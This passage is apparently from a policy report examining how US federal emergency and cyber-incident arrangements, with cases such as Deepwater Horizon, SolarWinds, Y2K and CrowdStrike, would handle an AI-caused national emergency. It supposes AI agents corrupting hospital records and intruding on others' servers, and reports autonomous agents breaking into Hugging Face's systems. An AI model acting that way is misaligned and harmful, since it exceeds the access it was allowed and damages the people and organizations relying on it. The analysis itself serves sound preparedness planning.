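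If the President chose the Department of Homeland Security, both directives would apply, and they set different expectations for the lead agency and the agencies supporting it. Roller suggested reviewing Directive 5 for that reason. A review is under way, at least formally, since the White House listed both directives in its March 2025 order on preparedness. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published a year late in June, says the all-hazards approach to risk "has reached the limit of its utility". The strategy mentions neither directive, and both appear to remain in force.

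Parts of the strategy would suit an AI emergency. It reserves federal capability for events that no single state can manage or that no single company can coordinate, and it includes payment systems among the things to keep running. But it also tells planners to avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", and officials could easily put a large AI failure in that category because there are few past cases to measure. The strategy discusses AI only as a technology for the country to build and use.

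### What FEMA can lend

A lead agency with little emergency experience can ask FEMA for planners and coordinators. The agency reimburses FEMA under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency buy services from another. In 2021, for example, FEMA helped the Department of Health and Human Services find and run shelters for about 27,000 unaccompanied migrant children, and the department paid it back.

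That department has a very large budget. A small agency that understood AI much better, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, might struggle to pay for a long deployment. FEMA can also reduce its support if it needs the staff for its statutory duties, which in practice means declared disasters come first. An AI incident during hurricane season would therefore compete with hurricane response for FEMA staff.

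FEMA had few people to spare even before the recent cuts. The Government Accountability Office's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports that 4 percent of the agency's incident management workforce was available to respond to a new disaster in November 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. The share was 12 percent on June 1, 2025, at the start of hurricane season, and 15 percent on July 4, when floods that killed more than 130 people began in Texas. These percentages partly reflect how many staff were already working on other disasters, but they suggest that a lead agency could not count on getting many people from FEMA quickly.

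FEMA had about 20,968 employees in April 2026, roughly 17 percent below its average of 25,134 for fiscal year 2025. More than 4,300 people left during that fiscal year. GAO found that FEMA had made its cuts without analyzing how many people it needed. GAO could not calculate comparable staffing gaps for 2025 and 2026 because FEMA had changed how it collects the data. When its own staff run out, FEMA can call on volunteers from elsewhere in the government, but only 240 were available for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 the year before, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

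FEMA is showing signs of recovery. In May 2026 it began offering new appointments to on-call staff whose contracts it had earlier declined to renew, according to NOTUS's *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says*. Former FEMA administrator Craig Fugate told Government Executive that the agency was filling positions and rebuilding programs (*FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, 2026). A federal judge also ruled that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had unlawfully ordered FEMA to cut its staff by half. DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin continued to defend a smaller workforce and said that technology could make up for some of the difference (Heckman, 2026, *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut*).

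### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers and sank the rig, leaving a BP well open on the floor of the Gulf of Mexico. More than 200 million gallons of oil escaped before the flow stopped on July 15, about eighteen times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled.

Oil spills have their own federal regulations, the National Contingency Plan, which puts a federal on-scene coordinator in charge from the start, so no governor had to prove that a state was overwhelmed. The Coast Guard supplies the coordinator on the coast and at sea, and the EPA supplies one inland. On April 29 the Secretary of Homeland Security declared a "Spill of National Significance" under the plan, as the *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report* records. It was the first such declaration, and it allowed the Secretary to appoint a National Incident Commander to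 direct the federal effort.

The Secretary chose Admiral Thad Allen, the head of the Coast Guard, as incident commander. Allen stepped down as head of the Coast Guard in May but stayed on as incident commander to concentrate on the spill, according to the Department of the Interior's *The Ongoing Administration-Wide Response to the Deepwater BP Oil Spill* (2010). A unified command for the Gulf region worked under him, with command posts closer to the affected coast. By the day the oil stopped flowing, the response involved about 44,000 people and more than 6,870 vessels, according to *Decision-making within the Unified Command*. FEMA contributed mainly public information officers and community relations staff.

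The government had the legal authority to direct the response, but BP and its contractors had the engineers, ships and underwater robots needed to close the well. In May, Allen told reporters that pushing BP aside would raise the question of who could replace it. The government therefore supervised the company. For instance, when BP closed a new cap over the well in July, nobody knew whether oil was escaping elsewhere through the seabed. Allen let BP keep the cap closed for a test on condition that it complete seismic surveys, watch for leaks and accept acoustic checks by a government research ship. On July 18 the National Incident Commander (2010) wrote to Bob Dudley of BP about a seep some distance from the well and other unexplained readings. *Deepwater Horizon’s Enduring Lessons* (Kitfield, 2010) reports that BP was also to carry out the final plugging of the well in August.

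Allen could impose such conditions partly because the government had people who could judge BP's answers. Scientists under Energy Secretary Steven Chu reviewed the company's data and its plans for the well. Without their help, Allen would have had the same legal authority but would have had to take BP's word for what was happening a mile underwater.

BP paid most of the costs of the Deepwater Horizon spill. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes the owner or operator liable for cleanup costs and certain damages without proof of negligence. A trust fund, financed mainly by a tax on oil, lets the government start work before the company pays. BP agreed in June 2010 to set aside $20 billion for claims, and in 2016 a court approved its settlement of about $20.8 billion with the federal government and five Gulf states.

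The Act also requires companies to plan for a worst-case spill and to arrange for people and equipment in advance. BP's plan for the Gulf listed walruses among the animals to protect. No walruses live there, so officials evidently did not read the plan closely before approving it.

Allen's main complaint was that the government was using two plans at once. The NRF leaves local officials in charge, whereas under the National Contingency Plan a federal officer directs the response. State and local leaders on the Gulf Coast were used to local control from hurricanes, and many resented federal direction. Allen wrote that trying to reconcile the plans during a major disaster "is not a good business practice" and called for changes to law, policy and doctrine. A follow-up by the national team of agencies responsible for oil and chemical spills, NRT (2012), recommended that the government harmonize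 the two sets of procedures as much as possible, a much milder change than Allen had asked for.

A plan for AI incidents could easily recreate this conflict. Shutting down a model that is failing in thirty states is a job for one national authority, because thirty governors cannot each negotiate with the developer. But states already open shelters and move patients, and they would not want to hand over that work. Planners could put a federal agency in command of the shutdown and leave shelters and patient transport under the NRF, but they would have to say in advance which plan prevails when the two overlap. For example, switching off the model in a hospital that depends on it would fall under both plans.

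### East Palestine

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. The derailment affected about 50 of the train's 150 cars. Twenty of those cars carried hazardous materials. Some cars burned, and some spilled their loads into a ditch that feeds a local stream.

The EPA led the federal response, tested the air and worked with its state counterpart. FEMA sent a senior response official and a regional incident management team to support the EPA. FEMA staff helped with planning and went door to door to check on families, and FEMA later appointed a coordinator for the long-term recovery. The agencies did all this without a Stafford Act declaration. Ohio requested one that July, but President Joe Biden refused to declare a major disaster.

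The law did not clearly require the federal government to refuse a disaster declaration for East Palestine, because the derailment caused a fire, and a fire can qualify as a major disaster whatever its cause. The government more likely refused because it could make the railroad pay. The EPA ordered Norfolk Southern to clean up the site under the Superfund law, which covers hazardous waste, and in 2024 the company agreed to a federal settlement worth more than $310 million. That is a sensible reason to refuse public money as long as the company is solvent and the law makes it liable. The reason is much weaker if the company is a small AI developer that claims would quickly bankrupt.

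The accident also showed how much a commander can depend on the company for facts. Three days after the derailment, crews released and burned vinyl chloride from five tank cars because the railroad's contractors feared that a chemical reaction would make the cars explode. The local fire chief, who was in command, had minutes to decide. Federal investigators concluded in 2024 that the burn had been unnecessary. The chemical's manufacturer had doubted that the reaction was occurring, but the railroad and its contractors had not told the chief.

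### An AI developer in BP's position

If a company's AI agents were corrupting records at thousands of businesses, and only the company could withdraw the model or restore an earlier version, the government would need the company's engineers to stop the harm, much as Allen needed BP's. A developer that runs a model on its own computers could probably stop it in minutes if it chose to, though, whereas BP took nearly three months to stop the oil.

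An AI developer may be less willing to shut down its system than BP was to close its well. The spilled oil was worthless to BP, and every barrel added to its penalties. An AI developer would be shutting down a product that earns money and that other customers are using safely. It might fear lawsuits from those customers, and it could argue in good faith that the shutdown would do more harm than the fault. Thad Allen, the National Incident Commander for the spill, had legal authority to settle such disputes with BP. No statute gives a federal coordinator comparable authority over an AI developer, although officials might be able to use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes.

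Officials responding to an AI incident would also know less than Allen did. His responders could see the oil from aircraft and listen for leaks from a government ship. The best evidence of what an AI system has done may be in the developer's logs, so the commander could be in the same position as the fire chief in East Palestine, who had a few minutes to decide and one company's account of the facts. Having independent experts ready and a right to see the logs might matter as much as the authority to give orders.

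Oil spill law provided a named lead agency, a liable party, a standing fund and a requirement that companies prepare response plans. For AI-induced incidents, the United States has only part of the planning requirement. No law or directive names a lead agency for such incidents as a class. Congress has not made developers liable as it did oil companies, so people who suffer losses have to rely on contracts and general liability law, which usually takes years in court and often requires proving fault. Agencies also have no fund to draw on in the first week.

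California has come closest to requiring company plans. A 2025 state law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which usefully gives emergency managers a way to learn of problems. But an oil company must name a person with authority to start the response and arrange for equipment in advance, and the California law requires nothing as concrete for shutting down a model.

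Some of these gaps would be easier to fill than others. The President could immediately name a lead agency for AI incidents, using the approach in Directive 44. A fund would need Congress, but even a modest one would let that agency pay for FEMA's help without drawing on its own budget. Liability is the hardest, because several companies may share the blame. One company may build a model, another may turn it into a product, and a utility may then install it carelessly. Responsibility for an oil spill can be divided in the same way. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon and Halliburton had cemented the well, but BP paid the claims and pursued the other companies afterward. Congress could similarly decide in advance who pays first after an AI incident, though it would have to choose between the developer, which can usually change the model, and the operator, which decided to use it on the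 grid.

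## How the federal government handles significant cyber incidents

AI systems run on computers, so officials facing an AI emergency would probably first use the federal arrangements for cyber incidents. These arrangements assign lead agencies in advance, do not require a governor's request, and have had their own fund since 2021. President Barack Obama established most of them in July 2016 through Presidential Policy Directive 41.

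### The threshold and the severity scale

The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, the information on them, or the infrastructure they control. Loosely, data has integrity if nothing has wrongly changed it, is confidential if only the right people can read it, and is available if they can get it when they need it. A flaw that nobody has exploited can also count as a cyber incident.

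A cyber incident is significant if it is likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Officials can treat a group of related incidents as a single incident. Harm to public confidence is enough by itself, so an incident that affects many people can meet this definition fairly easily. Corrupted medication records in one state's hospitals would very likely meet it, even though they could not be a major disaster under the Stafford Act.

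Agencies rate incidents on a six-level scale, the Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which the government published alongside the directive.

| Level | Name | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Unconfirmed or inconsequential |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect public safety, national security, the economy or public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May affect them |
| 3 | High | Likely to affect them demonstrably |
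| 4 | Severe | Likely to do significant harm to public safety, national or economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government, or lives |

CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, defines a significant incident as one at level 3 or above on a severity scale, though a level 2 incident can trigger some of the same response mechanisms. Under the draft, agencies on the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee, set the level by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they disagree. The scale is qualitative, so setting the level requires judgment.

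The original chart also has a column for the "intended consequence" of an incident, such as stealing data or causing physical damage. This column makes sense for attacks, but an AI system that goes wrong by accident has no intended consequence, so officials would have to rate the incident by its effects alone.

### Three lead agencies

Directive 41 divides the federal response into lines of effort that run at the same time.

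- **Threat response** means investigating the incident, working out who is behind it and disrupting them. The Department of Justice leads, acting mainly through the FBI.
- **Asset response** means helping victims protect their systems and finding others with the same weakness. The Department of Homeland Security leads, now through CISA.
- **Intelligence support** means building a picture of the threat and sharing it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads.

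Victims also have to keep their operations going, deal with customers and manage legal risks. A federal agency does this work itself when it is the victim. When the victim is a private company, the government typically stays informed but plays no part.

The three leads coordinate through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG), which also includes the agency responsible for each affected sector, such as the Treasury for banks. The White House committees can order the formation of a Cyber UCG, and two agencies on the Cyber Response Group can also request one. The government must form one if a significant incident hits a company on a Homeland Security list of infrastructure operators whose failure could be catastrophic. The list is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any AI developer is on it.

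A Cyber UCG has no commander comparable to Thad Allen in the Gulf. Under Directive 41, each agency keeps its existing legal authority and control of its own people. Disputes go up to the Cyber Response Group. This arrangement may be tolerable for a long espionage investigation, but it seems a poor way to decide within an hour whether a company must shut down a model.

The Obama administration's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lists the agency responsible for each sector of critical infrastructure, from dams to financial services, but it does not list AI as a sector. An AI developer would presumably belong to the information technology sector, which is Homeland Security's responsibility. Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (August 2026) describes a report urging the government to create an AI sector with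 CISA as its lead agency, which would at least make clear whom a developer should contact.

### When a cyber incident has physical effects

The cyber arrangements work alongside the NRF. CISA's draft plan covers only the cyber part of an incident. Other processes, chiefly those under Directive 5, cover the effects on people and physical infrastructure. If an incident has both cyber and physical effects, the Annex requires the Cyber UCG to join with the lead federal agency or the group managing the physical effects under the NRF.

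Suppose attackers disable a utility's control software in January and a city loses power. CISA helps the utility clean its computers and warns other utilities that use the same software, while the FBI looks for the attackers. FEMA supports shelters under the NRF. The Department of Energy works on both the cyber response and the NRF response, because it is responsible for the energy sector and also coordinates Emergency Support Function #12.

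Investigators may want the infected machines left alone so they can collect evidence, while the people in the shelters want the power back on. Directive 41 requires responders to balance investigation and national security against public safety and a quick return to normal. It does not rank these aims, so officials in the combined group would have to negotiate over them.

### SolarWinds

On December 13, 2020, the security company FireEye revealed that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the affected updates, some as early as that spring. The intruders had gone further into the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

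CISA issued an emergency directive the same night, ordering civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products. By December 16 the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had formed a Cyber UCG under Directive 41, with support from the National Security Agency. In January the group reported that the intruders were probably Russian. In April 2021 the government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, imposed sanctions, and deactivated the group.

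No one had to declare a disaster, and the lead agencies were known from the first day. That is an advantage over an AI failure that three departments might each treat as their own. But coordination was harder than the plan implied. The Government Accountability Office later reported that agencies had found it slow and difficult to share information with each other, and that the evidence available was limited because data had been preserved unevenly.

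CISA's order bound only civilian federal agencies. CISA could advise a bank or a hospital to disconnect Orion but could not require it. Private companies also did much of the work of cutting off the intruders. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy took over an internet address that the malicious code contacted for instructions, and used it to shut off many copies of the code. If a faulty AI model were in use across the government, CISA could probably order civilian agencies to disconnect it in the same way, but the order would not stop the model from running elsewhere.

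The government went further in a second case that spring, after attackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind small programs that let them back in. The White House set up another Cyber UCG that included private companies. The FBI then obtained a warrant to delete the programs from hundreds of privately owned servers without first getting the owners' consent. This is probably the closest precedent for the federal government accessing private computers to stop a harm at its source. However, the warrant relied on a court rule for investigating computer crimes that damage machines in many districts, and an AI malfunction may not involve a crime.

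Agencies paid for most of the SolarWinds response from their existing budgets. In March 2021 Congress gave CISA another $650 million for cybersecurity, and later that year it created a fund for future emergencies.

### The cyber response fund

In 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to rethink cyber defense, proposed a fund for responding to and recovering from cyber incidents. Congress created the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund in the infrastructure law of November 2021 and provided $100 million in five yearly installments.

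The Secretary of Homeland Security opens the fund by declaring a significant incident in coordination with the National Cyber Director, the President's chief adviser on cybersecurity. The Secretary must find that the incident is significant and that other available resources are probably not enough. CISA then coordinates asset response and can draw on the fund. The declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

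Under the law, the fund's authorities last seven years, until November 2028, and Congress does not appear to have ended them early. It is less clear how much of the $100 million is left.

The fund could pay for some things that a Stafford Act emergency declaration does not. The law allows grants to public and private organizations for replacing or improving hardware and software after a declared incident. Even a for-profit hospital with corrupted records could in principle get help rebuilding its systems, but $100 million would provide little to each hospital if hundreds needed help. The fund also does not cover what ordinary people would need during a long outage, such as shelter or lost wages.

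It is also legally uncertain whether an AI malfunction would qualify. Statutory definitions of a cyber incident generally include the words "without lawful authority", which Directive 41 omits. If the AI system had permission to access the systems involved and make the changes it made, the Secretary's lawyers might hesitate to conclude that the malfunction meets the statutory definition.

### A response plan that never became final

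Directive 41 called for a National Cyber Incident Response Plan, and the Department of Homeland Security published one in December 2016. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy ordered an update. In its *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023), CISA said it expected to finish the update by the end of 2024, but it had only reached a public draft by that December.

The 42-page draft does not mention artificial intelligence, which is odd because CISA had run two exercises on AI incidents earlier the same year. Under the draft, CISA would write further plans for particular sectors and contingencies, which could include an AI supplement. According to the draft, much basic work also remained eight years after the directive, including directions for how a Cyber UCG forms and operates, a process for scoring severity, and common doctrine with FEMA.

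Comments on the draft closed on February 14, 2025. In August 2025, CISA's web page for the project, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still had the draft but no final version. None appears to have come out since, so the published plan is still the one from 2016.

Directive 41 also appears to be in force. CISA's page still cited it in August 2025, and no public order seems to have revoked it. But the bodies around it have been weakened. In January 2025, the administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents. That August, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to move the work of its cyber threat center, which Directive 41 names, elsewhere in the office. The Department of Homeland Security also disbanded the council through which companies and agencies planned together, although Jamison (2026),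 in *White House, CISA Preview Cyber Strategy, CIRCIA Update & AI Security Initiatives*, reported plans for a successor.

In October 2026, CISA, which would lead asset response, was still recovering from major workforce cuts, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). In November, it gave its staff guidance on major risks and on its own ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). Companies have started to organize separately through a new industry group, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*).

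### What officials have prepared for AI

CISA has done most of its preparation for AI incidents through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and foreign governments. The collaborative held two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through an imagined incident. The first was in June at a Microsoft office in Virginia, and the second was in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies training data. The September scenario involved an attack on an AI system at a financial company. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises aimed to find out what information companies and the government should share, and how they could work together, in AI security incidents that go beyond conventional ones.

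CISA used the lessons in an AI playbook that it published in January 2025. The playbook, which is mostly about sharing information, sets out what a company should tell CISA about an attack on an AI system and what CISA will do with the report. Participation is voluntary, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies certain legal protections for what they share. In mid-November 2026, when that law was close to expiring, the White House's new AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

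A mandatory reporting rule is late as well. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the requirement takes effect only through a regulation. CISA proposed one in 2024, and it was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Meanwhile, CISA has added details from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' techniques, to its reporting form. The addition should help with reports of intrusions, but a hospital whose own AI agent had altered patient records would have little to enter in that part of the form.

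The Department of Homeland Security also planned an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share AI threat intelligence across infrastructure sectors. Many sectors already have their own ISACs, which collect reports from members and send out warnings. In February 2026 the AI-ISAC was still a plan, and it is unclear whether it has opened since.

The White House has since set up a similar arrangement, a coordination group launched in July in which AI developers and operators of essential services share information about software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), President Trump had given the job to the Treasury, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director, a list that does not include CISA.

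CISA was left out again in October, when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Experts interviewed for Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. During an AI incident, companies might hear from both the task force, which Directive 41 does not mention, and CISA, which had been left out of the preparations. The directive would still make CISA the lead for asset response. The President could quickly fix this by stating how the task force fits with CISA's role under the directive.

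### Which AI incidents count as cyber incidents

NIST took its working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident from the playbook. The definition applies only if something endangers an AI system, or a system it enables, "without lawful authority". Directive 41's definition is broader, so the two classify AI incidents quite differently. Directive 41 does not require an attacker or a lack of lawful authority, and its preamble lists malfunction and human error among the dangers to networks.

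| Event | Cyber incident under Directive 41? | AI cybersecurity incident under the playbook? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers poison the training data of a hospital's diagnostic model | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's ordinary servers | Yes | Probably not, unless the servers run or depend on AI |
| A hospital's own agent, using valid permissions, corrupts patient records | Yes, on the text | Doubtful |
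| An AI system balancing the grid makes an error and blacks out two states | Probably | Doubtful |
| An AI trading system places valid orders that crash a market | Probably not | No |
| A chatbot gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice | No | No |

The hospital's agent is the hardest case. It had a login and permission from the hospital to edit records, and it edited them badly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who used a valid login to look up a license plate for money did not exceed authorized access under the main federal computer crime law, because he was entitled to use the database. A lawyer could reason the same way about the agent, although the playbook is a different text and does not make the ruling binding.

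The playbook's definition can reasonably be read so that "without lawful authority" applies to endangering the system, and the hospital never authorized anyone to endanger its records. Nearly every harmful error by an agent would then meet the definition. But NIST puts malfunctions in a separate category, which suggests that officials read the phrase more narrowly, and a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing mistake will probably prefer the narrow reading too.

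The last two events in the table, involving the trading system and the chatbot, fall outside both definitions for a different reason. Every computer works and all the data is intact, but people lose money or take the wrong medicine because of what the AI system did or told them. Even the broadest reading of "lawful authority" would not cover these incidents, and a cyber response team would have nothing to repair.

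People who think the cyber arrangements are adequate can argue that the AI incidents most likely to become national emergencies are intrusions. An AI system that enters other people's computers has caused a cyber incident, whatever its motive and even if it has none. A developer who lets an agent work on the developer's own machines cannot authorize it to enter anyone else's. In July 2026, autonomous agents worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems, as Otto (2026) reported in *OpenAI*. On this view, that incident needed no new category.

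This reply is right that Directive 41 plainly covers such an intrusion, and CISA could start helping victims without first deciding whether the AI intended it. Asset response would also be useful for many malfunctions. If a faulty AI system blacked out one grid and forty others used the same software, finding and warning those forty would be the kind of work the directive gives CISA.

The other two lines of effort fit AI incidents less well. The directive describes threat response largely as collecting evidence, attributing the incident and pursuing whoever is responsible. The FBI leads it because a foreign government may be involved. If a developer reports on the first morning that its own AI agents caused the incident, attribution is finished, and the remaining task is to stop the agents, which is an engineering problem. The intelligence agencies may have little to add. The same would be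 true of a large outage with no attacker.

It is also unclear how responders should treat the developer. Under Directive 41, they generally defer to an "affected entity" on whether to notify other companies and the public, and they safeguard the details of what happened. This is sensible for a victim, but a developer whose agents attacked others could claim the same treatment if its own systems were also damaged, despite being the source of the harm. CISA would want immediate access to the developer's engineers and logs. But the FBI might have to consider whether the company had committed a crime, in which case the company's lawyers would probably want to review everything before the engineers handed it over.

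If there was no crime, the FBI could not get the kind of warrant it used to clean the Exchange servers. Neither Directive 41 nor the response fund gives CISA any power to order a private developer to shut down its agents, so in practice the Cyber UCG would have to ask the developer to do it.

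## Software failures with no attacker: the year 2000 problem and the CrowdStrike outage

The federal arrangements for cyber incidents work best when there is an attacker to catch. But software can also fail in many sectors at once because of an ordinary mistake, and an AI system might fail the same way. The government spent nearly two years preparing for one such failure, the year 2000 problem, which caused little trouble, but it had no warning of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

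### Preparing for the year 2000

In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so that "67" meant 1967. On January 1, 2000, uncorrected programs could read "00" as 1900 and produce wrong results or shut down. Chips inside other equipment had the same fault, and nobody expected to find all of them. One police department learned that its city's gasoline pumps needed repair because the pumps did a date calculation whenever someone used a fuel card.

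President Bill Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, with John Koskinen as chairman and members from more than 30 agencies. The council divided the economy into sectors and gave each to an agency that already dealt with it. Koskinen counted 34 sectors that October (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Emergency Planning for the Year 2000*, 1999). The Department of Energy took the energy sector. FEMA chaired the emergency services group, which included six federal departments and the American Red Cross. The group had to find out whether fire departments, ambulances and 911 centers would keep working, and FEMA had to plan the federal response in case other services failed.

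Koskinen told senators that the unusual danger was many failures at roughly the same time in different places. A hurricane damages one region, and the rest of the country can send help. In 2000 a town might lose its power plant, water treatment and transportation together, and so might the towns that would normally help it.

The administration also checked its legal powers in advance. In February 1999, Robert Damus, general counsel of the White House budget office, asked each agency what powers it had to respond, what would trigger them and where they fell short. FEMA (1999) replied that a computer failure would normally qualify only for an emergency declaration, and that FEMA had no authority to pay anyone to rebuild computer systems.

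FEMA's lawyers also thought that section 501(b), which lets the President declare an emergency without a governor's request, would probably apply only to property that the federal government owned or leased. President Trump later used it far more broadly for COVID-19, but a President who did the same for a nationwide AI failure might have to justify departing from this memo.

FEMA concluded that it needed no new powers. That was reasonable in 1999, because the owner of each faulty computer had the right, and usually the means, to repair it. The White House could usefully ask agencies the same questions about AI. It would probably find more gaps, because a hospital or utility that uses a developer's model often cannot repair it.

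### The year 2000 supplement

The Federal Response Plan, a predecessor of the National Response Framework, was an agreement among 27 federal departments and agencies, including the Red Cross. FEMA kept that plan for the year 2000 problem and added an operations supplement, which is probably the closest thing the country has had to an incident annex for AI. The Senate committee's early 1999 report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, describes the planned supplement as a basic plan with an annex for each of the 12 ESFs that existed then. FEMA aimed to publish it by July 1, 1999. According to the House Committee on Government Reform's *Year 2000 Emergency Management* (1999), Lacy Suiter, who ran FEMA's response and recovery directorate, said the supplement would set out what the federal government would do when governors made specific requests.

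FEMA needed information from others before it could write the supplement. Route Fifty's *FEMA calls on president's council for more help on 2000 preparations* (1998) reported that in November 1998 the agency was still waiting for the council's assessments of each sector's readiness. Industry associations were surveying their members for the council, and Congress had just passed a law protecting companies that answered candidly. FEMA also held workshops in its ten regions and asked its regional offices to assess each state. Planners writing an AI annex would need similar information about which hospitals, utilities and banks depend on which models, and companies might be just as reluctant to provide it.

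The supplement dealt only with consequences. The Senate committee noted that FEMA had no authority to address the causes of a computer failure or give technical help with repairs, although it could pass requests for such help to the council's partners in government and industry. FEMA's chief information officer, Clay Hollister, told Hankins in *Government Contingency Plans Readied As Year 2000 Deadline Nears*, "We're in the consequences business." Energy Secretary Bill Richardson put an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Council, in charge of coordinating the work for electricity. It linked 21 coordinators in the United States, Canada and Mexico by satellite in case other communications failed, and ran a nationwide drill in September 1999.

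This division of labor suited the problem. "Nothing about Y2K [the year 2000 problem] is preordained except the date," FEMA's deputy director, Michael Walker, told the House subcommittee. Engineers understood the fault and knew how to correct it, and a program repaired and tested in June would normally still work in January. Midnight would reach New Zealand about 17 hours before the East Coast, so the Senate committee wanted officials to watch for failures there and alert Americans.

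An AI developer has no such date to work toward. The developer may not discover a dangerous fault in a model until it causes harm, and may then take weeks to find the cause. Planners could still write the part of an AI supplement on shelter, medical care and public information, but they would have much more trouble with the part that Koskinen's council left to engineers.

### An untested response

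From December 28, 1999, to January 4, 2000, all 55 state and territorial emergency operations centers were open, with FEMA staff in each. Hardly anything went wrong, and the Congressional Research Service found no request for a disaster declaration. FEMA did have trouble with one of its own systems, which it had thought was ready. According to *Y2K After Action* (Suiter, 2000), the system could deploy reservists in 1999 but could not recall them.

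The country had spent about $100 billion on the problem, including $8.5 billion in federal money, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report. Within days, reporters were asking how that compared with spending abroad. The faults were real, as FEMA's reservists could confirm, but some people suspected that companies selling repairs had invented the danger. Nobody could observe what the unrepaired computers would have done, so it is hard to say how much of the spending was necessary.

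The quiet New Year also left the emergency response largely untested. FEMA was using a new reporting system built for the occasion, and Suiter acknowledged that it would have jammed if all fifty states had reported at once. Its designers expected states and FEMA's regional offices to deal with most problems before they reached Washington. That made sense for scattered failures, but a faulty AI model used nationwide could produce fifty reports in a morning, and officials would need to see them together to notice their common cause.

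Mutual aid was another weak point. Ellen Gordon, president of the state emergency managers' association, testified that states might be unable to help one another if the problem seriously affected all of them. One state's emergency manager told committee staff that he would hesitate to release resources while he was so unsure what might happen in his own state. A rumor that an AI model was failing everywhere could also lead states to withhold resources, even where the model was working.

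### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Microsoft Windows, where it can monitor for intruders. On July 19, 2024, the company sent customers a routine file that specified what the software should detect. The file referred to 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had not caught the mismatch.

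Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 percent of the total. Many belonged to organizations that other people depend on. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and banks, broadcasters and some 911 centers also had trouble.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed could not download the correction because they crashed again each time they started. Technicians often had to go to each computer, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key. Repairs took days at some organizations, and Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights. Customers of an AI developer might likewise need weeks to repair the damage from a faulty model, even if the developer switched it off within an hour.

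Federal agencies mostly shared information and dealt with problems in their own sectors. CISA circulated repair instructions, said that the outage was not an attack, and warned that criminals were using it to trick people. The Department of Transportation reminded airlines of their obligations to stranded passengers and later investigated Delta. Both agencies used their ordinary powers. The President made no Stafford Act declaration, and the government does not appear to have formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, although Directive 41 does not limit these groups to attacks.

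CrowdStrike had strong reasons of its own to withdraw the file, so nobody had to order it to. Its customers, and the customers they served, bore most of the cost. Delta estimated its losses at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike.

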